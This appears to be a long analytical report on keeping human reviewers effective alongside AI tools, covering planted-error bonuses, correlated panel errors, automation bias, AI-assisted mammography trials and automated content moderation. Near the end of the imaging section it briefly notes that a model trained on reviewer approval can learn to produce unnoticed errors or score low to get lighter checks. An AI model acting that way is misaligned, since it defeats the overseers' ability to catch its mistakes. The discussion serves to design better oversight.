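up to the maximum of 1. Extra effort pays only when the tool is wrong. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to pay $4 per right answer if the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and $40 if it is wrong 2% of the time. More elaborate formulas can slow the increase, but Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as the tool improves. That includes random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers.

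Their solution is to plant wrong suggestions and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If a share s of the items contain a planted error and the bonus is b dollars, the best effort in the example is

e = sb

which doesn't depend on how good the tool is. Planting errors in 5% of the items with a bonus of $16 produces an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.8 × $16, or 64 cents per item.

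Nobody has yet shown that this works as well on real reviewers. Yin and colleagues' reported savings of 70% to 80% of the budget come from tests on simulated annotators. They also assume that a reviewer who makes the maximum effort catches every error. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small, at 75 pence, but most people missed the reporting-rule errors, which suggests that they didn't understand the rules well enough to notice those errors, however large the bonus. Training would be a better use of the money for errors of that kind.

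### Why further reviewers add less

When several reviewers use the same tool, they share its mistakes. Shi and colleagues report accuracy for both individual raters and panels, so we can calculate how much the extra votes added. On the test items, a single unassisted rater was right about 58.9% of the time and a panel of three 64.6%, a gain of 5.7 points. The gain was about 2.5 points when raters had Sonnet's suggestions and about 2.8 when they had Gemini's questions.

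At $2 per rating, the two extra votes on each of 100 items cost $400. That is about $70 for each additional right verdict without assistance and about $150 with it. The tools may also have removed some random slips that voting would have corrected, but either way, the second and third reviewers added about half as many right verdicts per dollar when they had assistance.

The split between q₁ and q₀ shows how a tool does this. If reviewers have nothing in common except the tool, the error correlation between them is

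r = a(1 − a)(q₁ − q₀)² / (P(1 − P))

where P is their overall accuracy. A tool that pulls q₁ up and q₀ down widens the gap between them, and the correlation grows with the square of that gap. For Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences, of which the AI got 60.5% right, r is only 0.01 among unaided raters. Among those who saw its reasoning and verdicts, and whose accuracy was about 86% where the AI was right and 45% where it was wrong, r is 0.19. By the formula for the effective number of independent opinions, five such raters count as 2.8.

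| Panel size | No assistance | Reasoning and verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |
| 21 | 93% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60.5% |

Showing reviewers the tool's verdicts helps a little with one reviewer per item but does harm with five. In a very large panel, the majority follows the tool almost every time, so the panel is about as accurate as the AI alone, at 60.5%. Reviewers on real panels also share mistakes unrelated to the tool, so the column without assistance is far too optimistic. Jain and colleagues' unaided panels reached only 71% on these sentences. But the table does show that a manager can't assume a tool that helps single reviewers will also help panels.

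### A second crew member

Airlines have long relied on a second crew member to catch mistakes. Skitka tested whether this protects against over-reliance on the aid by having 48 students fly the simulator alone and another 96 fly it in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons and the co-pilot helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

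Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid hadn't announced, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. The average was 1.85 missed events out of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss only about 10%.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the job. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The multiplication problems must have distracted the co-pilots too, so the result doesn't prove that a second reviewer with nothing else to do would be useless. But it suggests that two people who watch the same screen with the same aid are a poor substitute for two who judge separately.

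Some of the crews and solo students also received training about over-reliance. The training reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of unannounced events they missed. An instruction gives the reviewer something to check, but when the tool gives no alert, the reviewer has to keep searching everything, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

Holding people accountable for their performance didn't reliably help either. In Mosier, Skitka and Heers's study of pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, it had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that hadn't been there, so a manager can't rely on reviewers' own accounts of whether they checked the tool.

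### Keeping some judgements independent

Reviewers could record their own verdict before seeing the tool's. Shi and colleagues propose this but didn't test it. The team would keep the original verdict even if the reviewer then accepted a wrong suggestion, and could count how often the tool led reviewers to correct a verdict and how often it led them into error. But reviewers would have to do the whole job unaided first, so the tool would no longer save time. The method therefore makes more sense for a few important items than for a queue of thousands.

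Planted errors are useful even without a bonus, because they measure q₀ directly. If the chatbot team planted wrong suggestions in 5% of its 7,500 weekly ratings, it would use 375 ratings, worth about $750, and learn q₀ to within about five percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that annotators have corrected in the past, but these exclude the mistakes annotators missed, so the measured q₀ would probably be too high. Some of the planted errors should also be faults the tool doesn't flag, since training helped Skitka's students least with those. The team must remove every planted error before anyone uses the results.

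Two reviewers using different models would still repeat many of the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and those of an unassisted panel. An oversight team would also have to pay for and test both tools.

Leaving some reviewers without the tool does more to preserve independence. Under the assumptions of the last table, a panel of five is right 78% of the time if two members work unaided, compared with 75% if all five see the tool's verdicts. A team with one reviewer per item can instead have an unassisted colleague judge a random 375 items a second time, again for about $750 a week. If the unassisted reviewer disagrees with both the tool and the assisted reviewer, a more experienced person should look at the item, because the assisted reviewer may have copied the tool's mistake.

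## A second reader or software in medical imaging

Many European breast-cancer screening programmes pay a second person to check every image, and researchers have run large trials in which software replaces most or all of that work.

### Double reading

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. A reader, usually a radiologist, either clears the images or calls the woman back for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Doctors call this a recall, but "call-back" avoids confusion with the other meaning of recall, the share of faults caught, which doctors call sensitivity.

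In double reading, two people judge each mammogram. By 2008 this was standard practice in at least 12 European countries, according to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*. When the readers disagree, programmes may use arbitration, in which a third reader decides, or a consensus meeting, in which two radiologists look at the images again and decide together. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that German radiologists read independently, and that a consensus conference or arbitration may follow. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, so the second opinion is less independent.

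The value of a second reader depends partly on the rules for settling disagreements between readers. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled 17 studies that compared two readers with one. Two readers generally found more cancers but also called back more women. With arbitration, the odds of finding a cancer rose by between 2% and 15%, while the odds of a call-back fell by between 4% and 8%.

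Double reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. In England, the second reading of 1,000 mammograms cost about £1,176 in 2007/8 prices, according to Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*. Together, these figures imply that second reading costs roughly £2,700 in reading time per extra cancer found.

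Double reading caught 73.8% of cancers in a recent Swedish trial. ecancer, citing a meta-analysis, reports that a second reader adds about 10% to the number of cancers found. If that figure applies to the trial, one reader would have caught about 67%, and two readers with unrelated misses would have caught 89%. Actual pairs of readers catch fewer partly because many missed cancers are invisible on the mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were diagnosed after a clear screening result. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 cases, so more readers would probably not have helped the other 82 women.

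### One reader with early software

The first widely used software, computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram and left the decision to the reader. The CADET II trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. The trial included 31,057 women at three English centres, and most of their mammograms were read both ways.

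| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Women called back | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Share of call-backs that were cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The software nearly matched the second reader in detecting cancers but raised more false alarms. If the 227 cancers were all those that at least one procedure found, each procedure missed nearly 30 that the other caught.

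CAD still didn't save money. For a screening unit of average size, Guerriero and colleagues estimated that it saved £1,176 of reading time per 1,000 women but cost £664 for equipment, maintenance and training. The extra call-backs cost another £764 in follow-up tests, leaving a net loss of about £250. The result depended on whom the software replaced. If all the readers were radiologists, CAD saved £295 per 1,000 women, but if they were all lower-paid practitioners, it raised costs by £875.

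### Why American practice looked worse

In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, hospitals used CAD to assist that reader, not to replace a second one. CAD spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Fenton and colleagues studied American facilities between 1998 and 2002 and found that readers were less accurate overall with computer-aided detection (CAD). Their 2011 follow-up found more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it.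 Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. The mammograms were not randomly assigned, and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult ones. Even so, the data don't show a benefit from CAD, which was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

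Early laboratory tests made CAD look useful partly because they contained so many cancers. In the test set of *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 31 of the 120 women developed cancer within two years. In routine screening, only a few women in every 1,000 have a cancer that a reader can find. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on optimistic assumptions, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer that CAD revealed. A radiologist who has dismissed that many false marks may well also dismiss the mark on a real cancer.

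That doesn't explain CADET II, which took place in ordinary screening. But its readers had four days of training, while American hospitals were paid for each use of CAD whether or not it helped. American radiologists also called back about 9% of women without CAD, more than twice the English rate, so they may already have been following up most of the spots that CAD would mark. Inexperience with CAD is a less likely explanation. Taylor, Champness and colleagues suggested in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography* that readers might do better once they were used to the marks, but Lehman and colleagues' results didn't change when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD.

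Taylor and Potts also pooled ten studies of CAD added to one reader. CAD's effect on the odds of finding a cancer was between a 4% fall and a 13% rise, a range that overlaps heavily with the one for a second reader with arbitration. The clearer difference was in the odds of a call-back, which CAD raised by 9% to 12%. At the time, a manager had good reason to keep paying for the second reader.

### The MASAI trial

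By 2021 the software had improved a great deal. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested Transpara, a deep-learning program developed with more than 200,000 examinations. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to a procedure built around the program.

Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of women received each score. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious spots on images scored 8 or higher, but readers were told to judge the images before switching on the marks. They were also told to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

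*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which are cancers that surface after a clear result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

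| | Double reading | With Transpara |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. If each reading takes about a minute, as Guerriero and colleagues estimated for England, this saved nearly 800 hours. The trial didn't time the readings, though, so the actual saving depends on whether the software changed how long radiologists spent on each one.

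The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with Transpara, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result only just did so.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with Transpara and 93 without. Screening with Transpara found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Many of the other 65 cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those is itself harmful.

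The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues report that these were mainly small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which haven't yet spread into surrounding tissue, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers didn't increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

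### Routing and assistance together

MASAI combined routing with assistance, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to the extra cancers found. The saving in readings clearly came from routing, since one reading for nine tenths of the women and two for the rest averages 1.1 readings per woman, close to the actual 1.15. Routing may also have contributed to the extra cancers found. Removing a second reader can't find more cancers, but knowing which women were at higher risk may have led radiologists to look harder at their scans. Lång and colleagues note that in earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, about one woman in 18 on the double-reading list had a detectable cancer, compared with one in 157 overall.

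The scores, the marks and the instruction to call back the top 1% could each have helped too. A trial would need two more groups to separate their effects from the effect of routing: one with routing but no visible scores or marks, and one with assistance but two readers for everybody.

As a rough estimate using Guerriero and colleagues' English prices, the package in MASAI saved about £1,080 per 1,000 women by avoiding about 920 readings, and added about £230 in costs from 1.5 extra call-backs. The program would pay for itself at up to 85 pence per woman in 2007/8 prices, without counting any benefit from the extra cancers found. The old CAD software cost 66 pence per woman and saved slightly more reading time, but it lost money because it caused many more call-backs.

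### Other recent studies

Other screening programmes have also reported gains, though without random assignment. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, summarises two such studies. In one, programmes that used AI found 17% more cancers with 34% less reading work and 32% fewer false alarms. In the other, they found 18% more cancers. Differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of these gains, but are unlikely to explain all of them.

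Software can also act as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the case went to the consensus conference even when both radiologists had cleared it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading. It keeps the radiologists' first judgements independent of the AI, but it doesn't reduce the number of radiologists needed.

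*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a third use, tested in a randomised trial called ScreenTrustMRI. The AI selected women who had a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, and the trial offered half of those who took part an MRI scan, which is too expensive to give everyone. Here the tool is used to decide where a better examination is worth its price, not to read the mammogram for the radiologists.

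Better software won't necessarily repeat MASAI's gain. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. The update made the software better at recognising cancers that radiologists already catch, which could justify fewer readings, but apparently no better at recognising those they miss.

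### Radiologists who see a prediction

Showing radiologists good AI predictions doesn't necessarily improve their judgements. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their judgements, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated the two as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it's usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

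In other experiments, radiologists trusted a tool too much. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a tool in clinical use would have, so the study shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in a clinic.

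An AI tool can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. In a small British study that Sánchez also reviews, ten readers caught a median of 71% of certain cancers when working without AI, but only 39% when using an AI that had failed to flag them. This matters for MASAI's procedure because a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has seen the score. The interval-cancer results suggest that any such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere, at least for this program and these radiologists.

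### Detection after the software is gone

A tool may also change how well people work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In randomised trials, software that highlights possible adenomas on the screen has helped doctors find them. In one trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. In another, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

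The 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations done without the software at four Polish centres that had introduced it for routine use. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The doctors may have come to depend on the software's highlights and searched less carefully without them.

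But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, and other things could have changed between the two periods. The season was different, and once the software was available, the patients examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they couldn't adjust for those they hadn't measured. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

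In the trials, using the software raised detection by 9 to 14 points. Even if the whole six-point fall was real, a clinic would therefore still find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 40% of examinations. Below that, the loss on unassisted examinations could outweigh the gain. The calculation combines results from different hospitals and patients, but it suggests that occasional use is the riskiest arrangement. An oversight team that counts on its reviewers to take over when a tool fails faces the same risk, so it should test them without the tool from time to time.

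### Conditions that AI oversight often lacks

Screening researchers eventually learn who had cancer. In MASAI, biopsies showed which of the women called back had cancer, and follow-up revealed cancers that the readers had missed. A chatbot team has no equivalent, because users may never notice or report a wrong drug dose in an answer. The team can only estimate how many errors it misses, using careful second checks and planted errors.

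Even where outcomes exist, someone has to collect them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who see one alert at a time can't easily notice these error rates.

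Mammograms are also unusually stable. All the women in MASAI had the same standard views on the same make of machine, and the software stayed at one version. The trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its interval-cancer results were published in January 2026. An AI developer may release several models in that time, each with new kinds of mistakes, so last year's threshold for sending a tenth of answers to two reviewers could now send the wrong ones. In that situation, short, repeated tests are more useful than one very good trial.

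Finally, tumours don't adapt to what radiologists overlook, but a language model trained on reviewers' approval can learn to produce errors they won't notice, and a person attacking a system can keep trying until something gets through. Under MASAI's rules, a low score leads to a lighter check, so anything that learned to score low would get that check every time. A team that borrows the procedure should also send a random sample of low-scoring items to two reviewers, at least one of whom shouldn't see the score.

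## Content moderation: from hiring moderators to automating their queues

Social media companies check far more items than any screening programme, and scammers change their methods once a check starts catching them. For years the companies responded mainly by hiring more moderators. Meta and TikTok are now replacing many of them with software, and outsiders have trouble judging the result because the companies supply most of the figures.

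### How a post reaches a moderator

A post enters a review queue when a user reports it or a classifier (a program that scores posts for signs of a rule violation) flags it. Software also removes copies of known terrorist and child-abuse images, often before anyone has seen them. A moderator checks a queued post against the company's rules, then leaves it up, removes it or applies a milder measure such as a warning label. Hard cases may go to several moderators. A user whose post is removed can appeal, and the company then reviews the post again.

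Thomas, Kelley and colleagues point out in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) that moderators also label the data used to train and test the classifiers. Their mistakes can therefore affect posts that no moderator opens, much as annotators' mistakes in RLHF can affect model outputs that no annotator sees.

Appeals reveal some wrongful removals but not the violations that moderators missed. To estimate those, Meta labels a sample of the content users see and publishes the prevalence, the share of views that went to content that breaks its rules.

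### The hiring years

In May 2017, after several people had broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg promised to add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 the company already had. By 2020 Facebook had about 15,000, most of them employed by contractors. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Paul Barrett of New York University put the totals at about 10,000 for Google, which owns YouTube, and about 1,500 for Twitter.

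Users and software were flagging about three million Facebook items a day. Divided among 15,000 people, that is 200 each, or 2.4 minutes per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. The real pace must have been faster, since not everyone works every day. In 2018 Zuckerberg had written that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. From that error rate and the daily total, Barrett estimated 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate is rough because Zuckerberg didn't say how many of the mistakes were wrongful removals and how many were missed violations.

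Barrett wanted the companies to double the number of moderators and employ them directly. With more moderators, each would have more time for difficult posts. Direct employment would bring better pay and medical care, and closer contact with the people who write the rules. Barrett also argued that the companies had neglected countries where they had grown quickly, such as Myanmar. According to a Reuters investigation published in 2018, only two of the people reviewing Facebook posts in early 2015 spoke Burmese.

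Facebook could have afforded another 15,000 moderators. At $20 an hour, their wages would have cost about $600 million a year, less than 1% of the company's 2020 revenue. It is much less clear whether they would have halved the mistakes. Dave Willner, one of Facebook's first moderators, described an early test in a talk published by Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*. Twelve full-time employees with a year's experience separately decided which images of suspected child sexual abuse to report to the authorities, and they agreed only about 40% of the time. Doubling the time per image wouldn't have given them a shared understanding of the rule. Longer rules might not have helped either, because in Willner's experience people can't apply more than five or six pages while making a thousand decisions a day.

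Staff turnover adds to the cost of a large workforce. Willner said people on Airbnb's outsourced safety teams stayed about nine months on average. At that rate, a company with 30,000 moderators would have to hire and train 40,000 people a year to stay the same size. This makes Barrett's case for direct employment look stronger than the case for doubling the workforce, since better jobs would probably keep people long enough to become good at the work.

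### Moderators who can't read the post

A moderator who reads only English can't check posts in Arabic, so a company can hire more moderators without better protecting some of its users. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to publish the number of moderators for each official EU language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares these numbers with the volume of posts and finds large gaps. On X, Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts, according to The Media Leader. Portuguese had 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Spanish and Arabic had 7%. YouTube, by contrast, had more moderators per post for most of the languages it covered than for English.

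A minimum team size may partly explain the difference between Italian and Bulgarian. Keeping one Bulgarian speaker on duty around the clock takes at least four or five employees, however few posts there are. That would explain the generous ratio for Bulgarian, but not why X had so few moderators for Italian or Spanish. Small languages can still have too few moderators in absolute terms, and INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compares Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, found very limited capacity for them.

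Automation could fill these gaps, because the same model can read many languages. Meta (2026) says its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. But a system can process posts in a language and still moderate them inaccurately. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X published accuracy figures by language, which leaves out TikTok, the platform it found to be the most automated.

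### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos without human review.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

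Removals nearly doubled, and so did the share of appeals that succeeded. Human reviewers had evidently been stopping many wrongful removals. But people appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so nobody knows how many were wrong. The number of wrongful removals in the second quarter would be 160,000 if every wronged user appealed, or 5.6 million if the removals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often as the appealed ones.

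The comparison doesn't isolate what reviewers contribute. YouTube deliberately removed more of the doubtful videos in sensitive areas such as child safety, and set aside extra staff for appeals. It also issued fewer penalties to the owners of videos that software had removed, which gave them less reason to appeal. People were at home and may have uploaded different videos. The first quarter also includes the last two weeks of March, when the change had begun.

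Facebook's reviewers also went home, but Facebook acted on less suicide and self-harm content in the second quarter than in the first. With fewer reviewers, a company can let software act on weaker evidence and remove too much, or it can wait for a person to review the content and leave too much online. YouTube chose the first option for some kinds of video, and by September it was bringing back more human reviewers.

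The share of removals that start with software was almost useless as a guide to how much human review took place. In both quarters, software first flagged more than 90% of the videos YouTube removed, but the share that a person reviewed before removal changed.

### Google's live pilot

Thomas and colleagues tested a less drastic use of software on a queue of user reports at Google. The queue covered more than 20 policies, and about 90% of the reports were mistaken. They wanted a language model to dismiss harmless posts and leave the rest to people.

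The researchers wrote one prompt for all the policies and simplified the rules so that the model would err towards sending posts to a person. For instance, a ban on dehumanising people because of their race could become a rule against mentioning someone's race. For 30 days, the model and the usual human process both judged a random sample of 2,700 reported posts. The model could have removed 41.5% of the posts from the review queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations in it. This saving is an estimate because the model's verdicts had no effect on the posts.

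Out of 1,000 reports, about 100 are violations. The model dismisses 415 reports, including about 5 violations. Moderators read the other 585, of which 16% are violations instead of 10%. The model finds a little under half of the harmless posts. In the same researchers' earlier test on 50,000 comments, it found between 85% and 99% of the harmless comments at about the same recall. That test used a separate prompt for each of four policies, with examples matched to each comment. A single prompt for 20 policies was evidently much worse at separating harmless posts from violations.

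The 95.1% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points because the sample contained only about 270 violations. It also counts only violations that people recognised. Thomas and colleagues checked 400 of the comments on which the model and the original moderators had disagreed in the earlier test, and sided with the model about 42% of the time. They weren't trained policy experts, so this figure is rough, but a fair number of the model's apparent mistakes were probably moderator errors.

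The filter's value depends on how the company uses the time it saves. Thomas and colleagues cite a price of 8 cents for a human judgement, roughly a hundred times the price of a model's. On 100,000 reports, the filter saves about $3,300 in human judgements and misses about 490 violations. If moderators had been reading every report, the company saves less than $7 for each violation it misses, which looks like a bad bargain. But if moderators only have time for 58,500 reports, they would see 5,850 violations by reading in random order and about 9,500 by reading the reports the filter selects. Companies that filter first usually do so because they have more reports than their moderators can read.

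In a separate pilot, the model also helped moderators by highlighting the words that had led to its verdict. Moderators' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, while the time they took didn't change significantly. These are large gains, but the pilot compared two weeks with the highlights to the two weeks before, with just over 500 posts in each period. The moderators had volunteered for the feature, the posts may have been easier in the second fortnight, and all the content was in English. Thomas and colleagues also didn't report how moderators did when the highlights pointed to the wrong words, so we can't tell whether over-reliance offset part of the gain.

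### Ranking a day of tweets

In a much larger test, software was also better at sorting posts than at deciding on them. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took 540,000 tweets from a complete record of one day in September 2022, before Twitter became X. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy, and 80% of those were still online five months later. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets.

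No classifier could find most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless content. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the same problem, but the researchers gave it no examples to learn from, and a newer or specially trained model might do better. Many of the false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group.

The classifiers' rankings were more useful. On average, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. A moderator reviewing those tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample.

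Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators working down a list of tweets ranked by likely hatefulness and early engagement, such as likes and replies. They used engagement to approximate how many people saw a tweet. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. As with the headcounts, there were gaps between languages. English, French and German users would have been spared a meaningful amount of exposure, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users almost none. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because the classifier was worse in Arabic.

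At $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of exposure in German would cost about $21 million a year (plausible range $8 million to $30 million). In English it would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. These figures are based on slower reviewing than platforms probably use, so the true cost may be lower. But the study's annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, and hiring more staff wouldn't remove that disagreement.

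### Meta and TikTok replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to deploy a system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods, and to have people make decisions such as whether to restore a disabled account on appeal.

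At Meta, language models have already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta plans to raise this share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources expect the change to save billions of dollars, which they think will help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says its latest tests show that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations.

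Employees give a very different account. Staff told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" remained and that some teams had vanished, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI often removed posts it shouldn't, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get these decisions reversed. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one insider told the Financial Times there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

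These employees have seen the system from the inside, but they are few, their jobs are at risk, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to a newspaper. Meta chose which tests to publish and hasn't said what counted as a mistake. In March it reported that one system had caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The later average gain of 10% is far smaller, so that example can't have been typical.

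Both accounts could be true. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but Meta has it make twice as many decisions, the number of mistakes rises by 74%. An average can also hide a decline in accuracy in smaller languages. Suppose those languages account for 5% of all mistakes. Mistakes there could double, and the total would still fall by 13% if mistakes in the other languages fell by 19%.

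Meta's regular reports don't show a general decline in precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. However, these are worldwide averages for periods that ended months before the employees spoke to the Guardian. Even at 91%, about one in eleven removals on Facebook is wrong.

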